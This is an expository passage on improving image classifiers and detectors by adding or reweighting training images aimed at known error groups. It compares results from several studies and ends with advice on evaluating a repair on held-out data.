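Adding training images that target a known weakness usually improves a model more than adding random images. Chen and colleagues found this for classification and other tasks with HiBug2, which groups images by descriptive tags. For a network that locates people's joints, adding images from the worst groups raised average precision, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, from 0.822 to 0.839, while adding the same number of random images raised it to 0.829. For an object detector, the corresponding measure rose from 0.651 to 0.683, compared with 0.655 for random images.

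They also tested how repairing a single group affects other images. They chose white, sitting teddy bears and trained their bear classifier for 20 more passes on 20 new images of this kind. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the validation images.

| Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Other error groups that share one of these tags | 84.0% | 86.2% |
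| Error groups that share neither tag | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The repair also helped related groups, which suggests that several groups can share an underlying weakness, but accuracy on unrelated groups fell by 3.8 percentage points. Chen and colleagues think the network adapted too closely to the 20 images. Mixing them with ordinary training images might have prevented this, but the experiment did not test that. The experiment covered only one group and one network, so the size of these effects may differ considerably for other groups or networks.

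Yan and colleagues repaired eight groups of errors made by a person detector at once. They had found the groups, such as people with horses or inside vehicles, with the experts' help. They selected training images that resembled these groups and trained the detector for one more pass. They measured precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall for each group before and after.

The detector's mean average precision rose from 0.754 to 0.788 when the team selected the images by appearance, and to 0.785 when it selected them by matching the written descriptions. One more pass through the ordinary training images lowered it to 0.727, so extra training alone does not explain the gains. Each selection method worsened only one of the 16 precision and recall values for the eight groups. But the team measured the gains on the same validation images in which it had found the groups,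 so the improvement on new images may be smaller.

Instead of adding images, developers can give more weight to those they already have. Zhang and colleagues did this with images of bicycles partly hidden by a person. Average precision for bicycles, on a scale of 100, rose from 27.2 to 28.6 after ordinary extra training on all bicycle images, and to 33.6 when the images of partly hidden bicycles counted for more. The weighted version also used a different training procedure, which may explain part of the gain. Defuse, which trains on generated errors, made its traffic sign classifier worse on ordinary signs.

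After any repair, a developer should measure accuracy on the repaired group, on similar images and on all other images, using images that were not used in the repair. For an accurate classifier, accuracy on all other images matters most. In the digit example, extra training might fix all five errors on digits that people find easy to read. But if accuracy on the other 9,960 test digits fell by only 0.05 percentage points, five new errors would cancel the gain.
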